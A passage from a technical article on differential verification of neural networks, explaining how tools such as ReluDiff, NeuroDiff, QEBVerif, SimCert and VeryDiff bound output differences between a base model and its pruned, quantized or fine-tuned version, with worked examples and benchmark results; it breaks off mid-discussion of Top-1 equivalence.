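# Differential verification of neural networks, from small ReLU networks to fine-tuned transformers

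## What differential verification proves and how

Differential verification is a set of methods for proving how far the outputs of two closely related neural networks can differ on every input in a stated region. Usually, an engineer has changed the weights of a trained network, the base model, to make it smaller or teach it something, producing an updated model. Engineers mostly check such an update by running both models on test data. Tests can reveal a disagreement, but they cover only finitely many inputs. A proof covers every input in its region, even when there are infinitely many, as there can be with images or sensor readings. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, developed the approach for small networks whose weights had been rounded or deleted to save memory and power. Language models are far larger and contain operations that this first method did not handle.

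### What there is to prove

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer first applies an affine map to its input vector x, multiplying it by a weight matrix W and adding a bias vector b to give Wx + b. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The most common choice in work on verification is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting numbers, called activations, go into the next layer. In a classifier, the last layer produces one number per class, and the network's answer is the class with the largest number.

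Verifying a network means proving that a property holds for every input in some region. The region is typically a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input number, and the proof does not cover inputs outside it. Finding a property worth proving is itself difficult. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anybody who could would probably not need a network. Other properties do have exact definitions, for instance that small changes to an image do not change its class, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender. Equivalence of two networks is also exactly defined, and the base model serves as the specification, so nobody has to define the right answer. However, an updated model that repeats all of the base model's mistakes passes.

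The two main versions of equivalence compare a base model f with an updated model f′ over an input region X. Epsilon-equivalence holds if ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, where ‖·‖ measures the size of a vector, often by its largest absolute entry. It suits networks that output quantities, such as a steering angle. Top-1 equivalence holds if, for every x in X, f and f′ give the same class the highest output, which is what matters to the user of a classifier.

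Neither property implies the other. If the base model's two highest outputs are 5.00 and 4.99, an update that moves each by 0.01 can swap their order, so the two models may satisfy epsilon-equivalence with a very small ε and still predict different classes. An update that doubles every output preserves every predicted class but can violate epsilon-equivalence by a wide margin.

### Why no method decides every case quickly

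Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding epsilon-equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Here the certificate is an input on which the two networks differ too much, which can be checked by running both. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for a "yes". A coNP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, so a fast algorithm for all equivalence questions would also solve many logic and scheduling problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

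The problem is hard because ReLU neurons can express logic. Bollig gives the standard argument for a single network. Take a condition such as "A or B or C" and represent each letter by an input that is 0 for false and 1 for true. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) equals 0 when all three are false and 1 otherwise. A network can add up many such expressions, and its output can reach the number of conditions only if all the conditions can hold together. Deciding whether they can is a classic hard problem. Teuber and colleagues extend this result to pairs of networks. They take an arbitrary network and build a second one by attaching an encoding of a condition on its outputs, so that the two differ by ε somewhere exactly when some input meets the condition. Comparing two arbitrary networks is therefore no easier than analysing one.

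So every known method that always reaches an answer can take time exponential in the size of the networks. A ReLU neuron is either off or on, and thirty neurons that could each be in either mode have more than a billion combinations. But the theorems concern the worst case. The 2021 paper notes that a verifier usually encounters far fewer combinations than the maximum, and the proofs don't rule out a quick answer for two very similar networks.

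### Bounding the outputs of one network

Since exact answers take a lot of computation, most verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can produce on the region and usually some that it cannot. If everything in this set has the desired property, so does every real output. This method is sound, meaning that it never proves a false property. It can fail to prove a true one, though, because a violation in the set may be a false alarm, caused by one of the extra values. Tools therefore run the networks on sample inputs to look for a real violation, and refine the set if they find none. If time runs out before they find a proof or a real violation, the result is "unknown".

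The simplest over-approximation bounds each neuron's value with an interval. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) use a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron receives x₁ + x₂, the other receives x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of their values after ReLU. The first neuron's input lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so its value after ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Adding the intervals gives an output between 0 and 3, but the true maximum is 2. The output can't reach 3 because the first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second reaches 1 only if x₂ is 0. The interval bound is too loose because it ignores that both neurons depend on x₂.

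Zonotopes preserve such links. A zonotope is the set of points obtained by adding to a centre a list of vectors, called generators, each scaled by any number between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the scaling numbers. The two hidden neurons then receive 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂. An affine map loses no precision, because it only multiplies the centre and the generators by the weights and shifts the centre by the bias. The bounds of a value are its centre plus and minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

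The analysis loses precision at ReLU. The second neuron is unstable, meaning its input can be negative or positive within the region, and the graph of ReLU has a bend there that no zonotope can represent exactly. The verifier replaces the bent line with a sloping band that contains it. If the input runs from l to u, the band has slope u/(u − l), here one half, and one new generator e₃ accounts for its thickness. The second neuron's value becomes 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, and the output becomes 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between 0 and 2.5. (Athavale and colleagues make the band twice as thick and get 0 to 3.) This range is tighter than the one from intervals, but its upper end is still above the true maximum of 2, so a verifier that had to show that the output never exceeds 2.2 would raise a false alarm. Every unstable neuron adds this kind of slack, and later layers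 multiply it by their weights.

The usual remedy is to split the input region into smaller boxes and bound each separately, since a neuron that is unstable on the whole region may be always on or always off in part of it. The choice of split matters. Paulsen and colleagues consider the function ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂), with x₁ between 1 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds it between 4 and 17. Halving the range of x₁ gives 4 to 12 and 9 to 17, which together cover the same range. Halving the range of x₂ at zero makes both unstable neurons stable in each half, and the result is 5 to 16, which is exact. One can try both splits when there are two inputs, but with hundreds of inputs, halving every range would produce more boxes than any computer could process, so a verifier needs a good way to predict which few splits will help.

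### Tracking the difference

These tools can bound the base model and the updated model separately, and subtracting those bounds then bounds the difference, but the result is nearly always too loose to use. Suppose the base model computes ReLU(x) and the updated model computes ReLU(0.9x), for x from 0 to 10. The first output lies between 0 and 10, and the second between 0 and 9. Subtracting the intervals pairs the smallest value of each output with the largest value of the other, which gives a range of −9 to 10 for the difference. But both models receive the same x. Before the ReLU, their values differ by x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which is between 0 and 1, and the ReLU changes neither value because neither is negative. Tracking the difference directly therefore gives the exact range, 0 to 1, while subtracting the intervals gives a range nineteen times as wide.

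Differential verification does this at every layer. It pairs each neuron of the base model with the neuron in the same place in the updated model and pushes a bound on their difference through both networks in step. This requires the two to have the same layers in the same order, or nearly so. At the input the difference is zero. Suppose that the activations entering some layer are a in the base model and a′ in the updated model, that d = a − a′, and that the layer has weights W and bias b in the base model and W′ and b′ in the updated one. The difference after the affine map is then

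d_new = W d + (W − W′) a′ + (b − b′).

The new difference equals the base weights times the old difference, plus the weight change times the updated model's activations, plus the bias change. This rule is exact, because adding and subtracting Wa′ in Wa − W′a′ gives W(a − a′) + (W − W′)a′. Paulsen and colleagues instead use the updated weights in the first term and the base model's activations in the second.

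The ReLU step is approximate, but it loses much less precision than subtracting separate bounds. Paulsen and colleagues compare ReLU(2.1x) with ReLU(2x) for x between −1 and 1, where both neurons are unstable. Subtracting separate bounds gives a difference between −2 and 2.1. But the values before the ReLU differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1, and ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

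The gain is easiest to see with two identical networks. For two copies of the small network with inputs x₁ and x₂, separate zonotopes each introduce their own error generator at the unstable neuron, and the two errors do not cancel on subtraction. With the thick band that Athavale and colleagues use, the computed bounds on the difference are −1 and 1, and the thinner band only halves this range. With the difference rule, the bound starts at zero and stays there because no weights differ. The 2021 paper by Teuber and colleagues instead enumerates the on and off modes of both networks. This works poorly on near-copies because two paired neurons with almost equal weights switch modes at almost the same place. The enumeration then does double work on extremely thin slices of the region, where numerical solvers become unreliable. For networks whose weights have only been truncated, the paper recommends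 differential tools.

The second term of the rule, (W − W′)a′, grows with the range of the activations as well as with the size of the weight change. In the example above, letting x run to 1,000 instead of 10 raises the bound on the difference from 1 to 100, although the update is the same. The term also grows with width. If a neuron has 1,000 incoming weights, an update moves each by 0.001, and the activations range up to 10, this term alone can contribute 10 at that neuron. The verifier gets the range of a′ by bounding the updated model on its own. Any slack in those bounds therefore loosens the bound on the difference at every layer whose weights have changed, and the first term carries that slack through all the later layers. As a result, a small update keeps both terms small on a narrow region but may not on a wide one.

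### Transformers, and the ways of changing them

A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, combines affine maps with several operations that ReLU networks lack. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table assigns each token a vector, and a stack of layers revises these vectors. Each layer contains a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part is a small network of the kind described above, often with a smoother function in place of ReLU, and it processes each token's vector separately. The attention part moves information between tokens.

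Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. In Bollig's description, each head has three weight matrices, Q, K and V. For a token with vector x, the head computes a query Qx. For each token i that it may attend to, with vector zᵢ, it computes a key Kzᵢ and a value Vzᵢ. The score aᵢ is the dot product of the query and the key, usually divided by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)), which are positive and add up to one. The head outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

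The difference rule covers the three matrices, since each is an affine map. It does not cover the score, which is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, or softmax, in which every weight depends on every score. Bollig observes that researchers have so far paid little attention to verifying transformers.

A residual connection adds the input of an attention or feed-forward part to its output, so each part corrects the vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalization, in its original form, subtracts the mean of the entries in a token's vector, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. This keeps the activations in a workable range during training, but it requires dividing by a quantity that depends on the input. After the last layer, an affine map produces one number for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts these into probabilities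 for the next token.

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, often followed by retraining to recover lost accuracy. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, for instance in 16 bits instead of 32. In Paulsen and colleagues' running example, it rounds 1.9 to 2. Both updates usually aim to preserve the network's behaviour.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains the model further on new data, by freezing the original weights and adding the product of two thin matrices to chosen weight matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while two factors of width 8 have 65,536 in total. The weight change in the difference rule is then this product with its sign reversed, which has low rank even when its entries are not small.

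Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then trains the language model to produce answers that earn a higher reward. RLHF can alter every weight, and engineers use it to change what the model writes, so they do not aim for epsilon-equivalence with a small ε on all inputs.

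## Pruned and quantized classifiers: ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

Storing the weights with fewer digits changes a network less than the other updates just described. Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff only on this update, with classifiers of at most 4,096 hidden neurons. They also name pruning as a use but did not test a pruned network. Later the same year, Paulsen and Wang (2020) tightened ReluDiff's bounds in *NeuroDiff* and tested the result on the same networks with the same update.

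### Two identical networks

To show the need for a new tool, Paulsen and colleagues joined two copies of one network into a larger network whose output is the difference between the copies, which is zero for every input. They then tried to prove with existing verifiers that this output stays within a small bound ε of zero. DeepPoly, a leading verifier for single networks, can't prove this however long it runs, and ReluVal, another, ran for several hours without finishing. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second for any ε, however small.

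The two older tools, ReluVal and DeepPoly, bound each neuron's value with a symbolic interval, whose lower and upper bounds are linear expressions in the inputs, such as 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂. If every neuron is stable, these expressions are exact, and those from two identical copies of a network cancel. At an unstable neuron, ReluVal replaces the expressions with plain numbers, so the errors in the two copies don't cancel, as with the separate zonotopes in the previous section. DeepPoly uses sloping bounds that lose less precision, but it still approximates each copy separately. It also doesn't split the input region, so extra time doesn't help. ReluVal does split the region, but it has to keep splitting until very few neurons are unstable in any piece.

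### ReluDiff's forward pass

For each pair of neurons, ReluDiff keeps separate intervals for the base model's value, the updated model's value and their difference. At an affine step, its version of the previous section's difference rule uses the updated weights and the base model's activations. Differences in this section are the updated value minus the base value, the opposite sign from before.

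In one of the paper's examples, x₁ lies between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5. A neuron in the first hidden layer receives 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ in the base model and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the updated one. Both models get the same inputs, so the difference comes only from the weight changes. It is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1.

The ReLU step is harder because either neuron can be always off, always on or unstable, which makes nine cases. Suppose that before ReLU the base value lies between l and u, the updated value between l′ and u′, and the difference between p and q. The difference after ReLU then has these bounds:

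| | Updated neuron off | Updated neuron on | Updated neuron unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base neuron off | 0 | l′ to u′ | 0 to u′ |
| Base neuron on | −u to −l | p to q | max(−u, p) to max(−l, q) |
| Base neuron unstable | −u to 0 | min(l′, p) to min(u′, q) | min(0, max(−u, p)) to max(0, min(u′, q)) |

The published algorithm has a slightly looser upper bound in the last cell; the appendix proves the tighter bound given here. When both neurons are stable, ReluDiff keeps the symbolic expressions and loses no precision. In the other cells, it uses numeric bounds.

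The formulas come from writing the updated neuron's input as n + d, where n is the base neuron's input and d is the difference. If the base neuron is on and the updated one is unstable, the difference after ReLU is ReLU(n + d) − n. This equals d when n + d is positive and −n otherwise, so it is always the larger of −n and d. For example, if n lies between 1 and 5 and d between −2 and −1, the table bounds the difference after ReLU between −2 and −1. Bounding the two neurons separately gives 0 to 4 for the updated one and 1 to 5 for the base one. Subtracting these gives −5 to 3, a range eight times as wide.

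In the example with x₁ and x₂, both neurons are unstable because the base value ranges from −2.9 to 9.3 and the updated value from −2 to 10. The table bounds their difference between 0 and 1.1, while separate bounds give −9.3 to 10. The full network has two hidden layers of two neurons each. At its output, ReluVal's separate intervals bound the difference between −25.76 and 22.93. Joining the two networks into one first narrows this only to −21.36 to 19.13, while a single pass of ReluDiff gives −0.53 to 6.81.

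### Choosing which input to split

If a pass doesn't prove the property and sampling finds no violation, ReluDiff halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on each half. ReluVal's rule of splitting the input that most affects the output is a poor choice here, because an input can change both networks' outputs a lot while barely changing their difference.

ReluDiff therefore estimates how fast the difference changes with each input. It works from the output of each network back to the inputs, multiplying by the weights and extending the interval to include zero wherever a neuron is unstable. This gives a range for each network's gradient, and subtracting the two gives a range for the gradient of the difference. ReluDiff multiplies the size of that gradient by the width of the input's range and splits the input with the largest product. In the paper's example, ReluVal's rule scores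 x₁ at 1.65 and x₂ at 0.5, so it would split x₁. ReluDiff splits x₂ because the gradient of the difference can reach 1 in size for x₂, whose range is 1 wide, giving a product of 1. For x₁, the size is only 0.1 and the range is 1.5 wide, giving 0.15.

### What ReluDiff proved

The benchmarks cover three tasks. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise a pilot how to steer when another aircraft comes near. Their five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and their five outputs score the possible manoeuvres. Three networks of different sizes classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. Another network recognises activities such as walking or sitting from 561 statistics of a smartphone's motion sensor data.

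Paulsen and colleagues made each updated model by truncating the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point. For ACAS Xu they took input regions from earlier verification work. For the other tasks they built a box around each of 100 test inputs. On MNIST they either let every pixel change by up to 3 of 255 grey levels, or let three random pixels take any value. Each problem had a 30-minute time limit.

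| Networks | Hidden layers × units | Region | ε | Problems | ReluDiff proved | ReluVal proved | DeepPoly proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (45) | 6 × 50 | boxes from earlier work | 0.05 | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| MNIST | 3 × 100 | all pixels ±3 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 34 |
| MNIST | 2 × 512 | all pixels ±3 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST | 4 × 1,024 | all pixels ±3 | 1 | 100 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
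| MNIST (all three) | as above | 3 pixels free | 1 | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Activity recognition | 1 × 500 | all inputs ±0.1 | 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 properties, while ReluVal, the better of the two older tools, proved 413. Where ReluVal could finish, ReluDiff was much faster. On one ACAS Xu region, ReluDiff finished 42 networks in under a minute, while ReluVal needed more than six hours. ReluVal had to check over 66 million pieces of the input region, compared with about 66,000 for ReluDiff. On the smallest MNIST network, with all pixels allowed to vary, ReluDiff took 29 seconds in total and ReluVal took more than 26 hours.

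ReluDiff performs poorly on the largest MNIST network when all pixels can vary, leaving 78 of 100 problems unsolved. Splitting helps little there because halving one pixel's range leaves the other 783 unchanged. The paper describes the method as one for control applications with few inputs, and leaves open whether splitting one input at a time works well elsewhere.

### NeuroDiff's sloping bounds

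In seven of the nine cases, at least one neuron is unstable or the two neurons are in different modes. In these cases, ReluDiff usually discards information about how the difference depends on the inputs. Paulsen and Wang keep part of this information by bounding the difference with sloping lines, much as single-network verifiers do for ReLU.

The function to bound is z = ReLU(n + d) − ReLU(n), where n is the base neuron's input and d the difference before ReLU. Whatever n is, z lies between 0 and d, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never widens the gap between them. So it is enough to find one line that stays above both 0 and d, and another that stays below both. If d ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, these lines are

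z ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l)

z ≥ −l(d − u)/(u − l).

The upper line rises from 0 at d = l to u at d = u, and the lower line rises from l to 0. When d can't be negative, the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is d. When d can't be positive, the lower bound is d and the upper bound is 0. Because d has symbolic lower and upper bounds, NeuroDiff applies the upper line's formula to the upper bound and the lower line's formula to the lower bound. The lines can be tighter if one neuron is always on. For example, if the updated neuron is always on, z equals the smaller of its input and d, so d is an upper bound.

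Take a neuron that receives 1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂ in the base model and 2x₁ − 2x₂ in the updated one, where both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Both neurons are unstable, since their inputs range from −7.6 to 7.6 and from −8 to 8. The difference before ReLU is d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, both lines have slope one half, and the bounds are

0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2 ≤ z ≤ 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2.

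ReluDiff's bounds for the same neuron are −0.4 and 0.4 for every input, a gap of 0.8, while the sloping lines are 0.4 apart at any one input. The sloping lines help when later layers combine this neuron with others that depend on x₁ and x₂, because the shared terms can cancel. They don't give a tighter limit on the largest possible value of z, since the upper line also reaches 0.4.

### Variables for hidden neurons

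The constant part of the lines, ±0.2 in this example, doesn't cancel in the same way. Suppose a later layer computes z − 0.9z, because z reaches the same neuron by two routes with almost opposite weights. The true value is 0.1z, but a verifier using the lines has to pair the upper line for the first z with the lower line for the second, which gives an upper bound of 0.05d + 0.38.

NeuroDiff instead represents some of these differences with variables, such as x₃, and passes the variables on. It substitutes the lines for x₃ only at the end, after the two terms have combined into 0.1x₃, which gives an upper bound of 0.05d + 0.02. The error generators of a zonotope, described in the previous section, also let terms combine before they are bounded.

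Giving every difference its own variable would take too much computation, because each variable enlarges the matrices that the verifier multiplies at every layer. To avoid long chains of substitutions, Paulsen and Wang also define each new variable in terms of the network's inputs only. If a neuron in the second hidden layer gets a variable, x₃ drops out of its bounds and can no longer cancel along that route. NeuroDiff therefore gives variables to unstable neurons in the earliest layers first, since their errors pass through the most layers. It caps the number of variables at a weighted count of unstable neurons, in which a neuron in layer k counts as 1/k.

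In the paper's small example, which contains the neuron above, bounding the two networks separately puts the output difference between −21.83 and 21.12. ReluDiff gives −3.11 to 2.56, the sloping lines narrow this to −1.97 to 1.42, and adding x₃ gives −1.65 to 1.18.

### What NeuroDiff proved

To make the comparison fair, Paulsen and Wang first gave ReluDiff the tighter single-network bounds that NeuroDiff also uses. The upgraded ReluDiff left only two ACAS Xu problems undecided at ε = 0.05, and NeuroDiff proved them all. But this tolerance is loose, since the networks' outputs range from −0.5 to 0.5 and a deviation of 0.05 in either direction spans a tenth of that range. At ε = 0.01, the upgraded ReluDiff left 52 problems undecided and NeuroDiff left 5. The paper's text gives 53 additional proofs, but its table adds up to 47. On one region, covering 42 networks, NeuroDiff finished in 3.8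 seconds, while the upgraded ReluDiff ran for two and a half hours and left five networks undecided.

On the largest MNIST network, NeuroDiff could handle changes of up to 6 grey levels in every pixel, while the upgraded ReluDiff began to have difficulty at 4. When 21 random pixels could take any value, NeuroDiff proved all 100 problems in 17 minutes, and the upgraded ReluDiff proved 30 in 40 hours. With 27 such pixels, NeuroDiff proved 83 and the upgraded ReluDiff proved none.

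The two additions work much better together than alone. With every pixel moving by 8 levels, a single pass of the upgraded ReluDiff bounded the output difference by 3.80 on average. Adding only the sloping lines reduced this to 2.39, and adding only the variables reduced it to 3.77, while adding both reduced it to 1.30. NeuroDiff became a standard baseline for later tools, including VeryDiff by Teuber and colleagues.

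### Why these cases were easy

The results depend on the base and updated models having the same architecture, so that every neuron has an obvious counterpart, and on the weight changes being tiny. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps about three significant decimal digits, so truncation normally changes a weight by less than 0.1 per cent. Rounding 1.9 to 2, as in the worked examples, changes it by more than 5 per cent.

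The input regions are small too. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can split their ranges many times. MNIST has 784, but its regions either allow each pixel only a narrow range or leave most pixels fixed. In NeuroDiff's results for the largest MNIST network, widening the allowed change per pixel from 3 to 8 grey levels loosened the average bound from one pass more than sixfold, from 0.20 to 1.30, with the same weight update.

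ReLU helps because it consists of two straight pieces. When both neurons in a pair are on, the difference passes through unchanged, and when both are off, it is zero. The smooth functions in transformers and gated recurrent networks have no such regions, though Paulsen, Chao Wang and others later extended the approach to gated recurrent networks.

ReluDiff's experiments bound the difference between the two networks' outputs only for the target class, with a tolerance of 1 on MNIST scores that typically lie between −10 and 10. Such a proof doesn't show that the updated model still recognises the digit, because it ignores the scores of the other classes.

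### Quantized activations and pruned neurons

Quantization for small devices often rounds activations as well as weights so that the hardware can use integer arithmetic. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a two-input example in which the largest error is 0.044 with rounded weights and 0.067 when the activations are rounded too. A bound for the weights alone would therefore be wrong for the network on the device. QEBVerif adds half a rounding step to the difference at each hidden neuron. It also accounts for a cap on each activation. An updated neuron can be at zero, at the cap or in between, or can move among these, which gives it six states instead of three. Combined with the original neuron's three states, that makes eighteen cases. If the resulting bounds are inconclusive, the tool encodes both networks exactly as linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers,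 and runs a general solver, which always reaches an answer given enough time. The bounds alone work well at high precision. With 10-bit weights and activations and the smallest input region, they proved all 25 problems on an ACAS Xu network, where subtracting separate bounds proved none. In the largest region they proved only 5 of 25. At 4 bits, the more elaborate of QEBVerif's two bounding methods proved none of the 25 problems in the smallest region, while subtracting separate bounds proved 15, so tracking the difference symbolically doesn't guarantee a tighter result when the rounding is coarse.

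Pruning whole neurons leaves the updated model with fewer neurons than the base model, so their neurons no longer match one to one. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) restores the match by putting each missing neuron back with a constant output of zero. The remaining weights haven't changed, so the whole difference between the models starts at the pruned neurons, where it equals the base neuron's full activation. Paulsen and Wang had already pointed out that setting a removed neuron's incoming weights to zero has the same effect, but they didn't test it.

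SimCert also gives up the demand that the property hold everywhere. It certifies that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region, for instance 99.99 per cent. The method starts from linear bounds like NeuroDiff's, which place the output difference between two linear functions of the inputs. If each input varies independently within its range, these functions have a known mean and variance, and a standard inequality limits how often they stray far from the mean. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, under which a quantity with variance σ² that never deviates from its mean by more than M exceeds the mean by t or more with probability at most

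exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

An earlier method for single networks, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which uses a quantity's range but not its variance. In the paper's example, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality certifies at least 13.9 per cent of the inputs, and Bernstein's at least 23.6 per cent. Both figures are far too low, since the two lines stay within the tolerance on about 78 per cent of the inputs.

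Li and colleagues tested pruning on a classifier for small colour photographs, with five layers of 2,048 neurons. They let 30 random pixels vary and compared the largest change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which each method could certify the pruned network. With 1 per cent pruned and a tolerance of ε = 0.015, NeuroDiff, whose bounds hold for every input, reached 0.460. SimCert at 99.99 per cent, which allows exceptions on one input in ten thousand, reached 0.500. With 5 per cent pruned and ε = 0.075, the figures were 0.310 and 0.372. Allowing these exceptions increased the certified change per pixel by between 9 and 20 per cent in these tests. The tolerance rose with the amount of pruning, up to 0.12 at 15 per cent, so the figures don't show how quickly pruning alone makes certification harder.

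The certificate also assumes that each pixel varies independently, but pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, and someone searching for a disagreement does not choose inputs at random. It does not identify the inputs on which the networks may disagree, so it suits random sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

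## Particle-physics classifiers: VeryDiff and the choice of property

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff bound how far an update can move a classifier's outputs (epsilon-equivalence), but such a bound doesn't guarantee that the updated model still chooses the same class (Top-1 equivalence). Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which can check both properties. They found that tracking the difference between two networks helps greatly with epsilon-equivalence and not at all with Top-1 equivalence. They therefore defined a new property, which requires agreement only where the base model is confident, and tested it on small networks that classify the products of particle collisions at CERN.

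### Three linked zonotopes

VeryDiff propagates three zonotopes through the networks together, layer by layer. One contains the base model's values and another the updated model's. The third, the differential zonotope, contains the base value minus the updated value and starts at zero.

All three zonotopes share the generators that describe the input region. Each unstable neuron adds an error generator to its own network's zonotope, and the differential zonotope can use these too, along with error generators of its own. A shared generator has the same value, between −1 and 1, wherever it appears. Teuber and colleagues prove that for every input in the region, some setting of the generators gives the true base value, updated value and difference at once. This is stronger than showing that each zonotope contains the right values separately, and the proofs about classes depend on it.

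At an affine step, VeryDiff applies the difference rule from the first section to the centre and to every generator.

Suppose a neuron receives x in the base model and 0.9x in the updated one, with x between −1 and 1, so that x = e₁. Both neurons are unstable. After ReLU, the base zonotope is 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂ and the updated one is 0.225 + 0.45e₁ + 0.225e₃. Subtracting them gives

0.025 + 0.05e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.225e₃,

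which lies between −0.5 and 0.55 because the errors e₂ and e₃ don't cancel. The differential zonotope starts instead from the difference before ReLU, 0.1e₁, and becomes 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

Now suppose the next layer multiplies this value by 2 in the base model and by 1.9 in the updated one. The difference rule gives

2(0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄) + 0.1(0.225 + 0.45e₁ + 0.225e₃) = 0.0225 + 0.145e₁ + 0.0225e₃ + 0.1e₄,

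which lies between −0.245 and 0.29. The true range is 0 to 0.29, and subtracting the separate zonotopes gives −1 to 1.145. The updated model's error e₃ does enter the difference, but only multiplied by the weight change of 0.1.

### The nine ReLU cases

As in ReluDiff, each neuron in a pair can be off, on or unstable. Let x be the base neuron's input, y the updated neuron's input and d = x − y.

| Base neuron | Updated neuron | Difference after ReLU | New generator for the difference? |
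|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | No |
| Off | On | −y | No |
| On | Off | x | No |
| On | On | d | No |
| Unstable | Off | ReLU(x) | No |
| Off | Unstable | −ReLU(y) | No |
| Unstable | On | d + max(0, −x) | Yes |
| On | Unstable | d − max(0, −y) | Yes |
| Unstable | Unstable | between 0 and d | Yes |

Six of the nine cases are linear in zonotopes that VeryDiff already has. If both neurons are stable, the difference is zero, x, −y, or d. If one neuron is off and the other unstable, the difference is the unstable neuron's output, up to sign. VeryDiff copies the approximation of this output from that neuron's own zonotope, which adds no further error.

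In the remaining three cases, the difference isn't linear in any of the zonotopes, so VeryDiff encloses it in a sloping band and adds a generator for the band's thickness. When the base neuron is unstable and the updated one is on, the difference is ReLU(x) − y, which equals d + max(0, −x), where d = x − y. Only the second term needs approximating, and it is small if x can't go far below zero. For x between −0.1 and 10, the band is about 0.1 thick, while an interval for ReLU(x) would be 10 wide.

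When both neurons are unstable, VeryDiff relies on the same fact as NeuroDiff, that the difference z after ReLU lies between 0 and d. If d ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, its band is

u(d − l)/(u − l) − max(−l, u) ≤ z ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

The upper edge of VeryDiff's band is the same as NeuroDiff's upper line. NeuroDiff's lower line can have a different slope, but a zonotope's band must have parallel edges. The two methods agree when l = −u. But when d ranges from −1 to 3, NeuroDiff's lines are 1.5 apart at d = 0, while VeryDiff's band is 3 thick. However, a zonotope keeps a generator for every approximation, so errors from any layer can cancel later, while NeuroDiff has variables for only some neurons.

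### From bounds to a proof

To prove epsilon-equivalence, VeryDiff takes bounds on the output difference from the differential zonotope and compares them with ε. If the bounds are too wide, it splits the region on one input, as ReluDiff does. It chooses the input by estimating how strongly each one affects the outputs, both directly and through unstable neurons. An error generator doesn't record which inputs made its neuron unstable, so VeryDiff stores this separately. Unlike ReluDiff, it scores an input by its effect on the two networks' own outputs, not on their difference. VeryDiff also drops the generators of inputs that can't vary, which saves time when only a few pixels of an image can change. Since it splits only inputs, it may fail to settle a query even with unlimited time.

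Proving that the two models choose the same class takes a further step, because the differential zonotope doesn't determine which output is highest. Suppose the base model chooses class k. For every other class j, VeryDiff looks for the largest possible value of the updated model's output j minus its output k. It considers only generator settings for which k is the base model's highest output and the base values equal the updated values plus the difference. These conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. If the largest value is zero or less for every pair of classes (90 pairs for ten classes), the two models agree on the whole region.

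### Why tighter bounds don't help with Top-1 equivalence

Tighter bounds on the difference don't help here, though they do elsewhere. Let m be the margin between classes k and j in the base model, defined as output k minus output j, and let m′ be the same margin in the updated model. If the update narrows the margin by c, then m′ = m − c. Top-1 equivalence requires m′ ≥ 0 whenever m ≥ 0 for every j.

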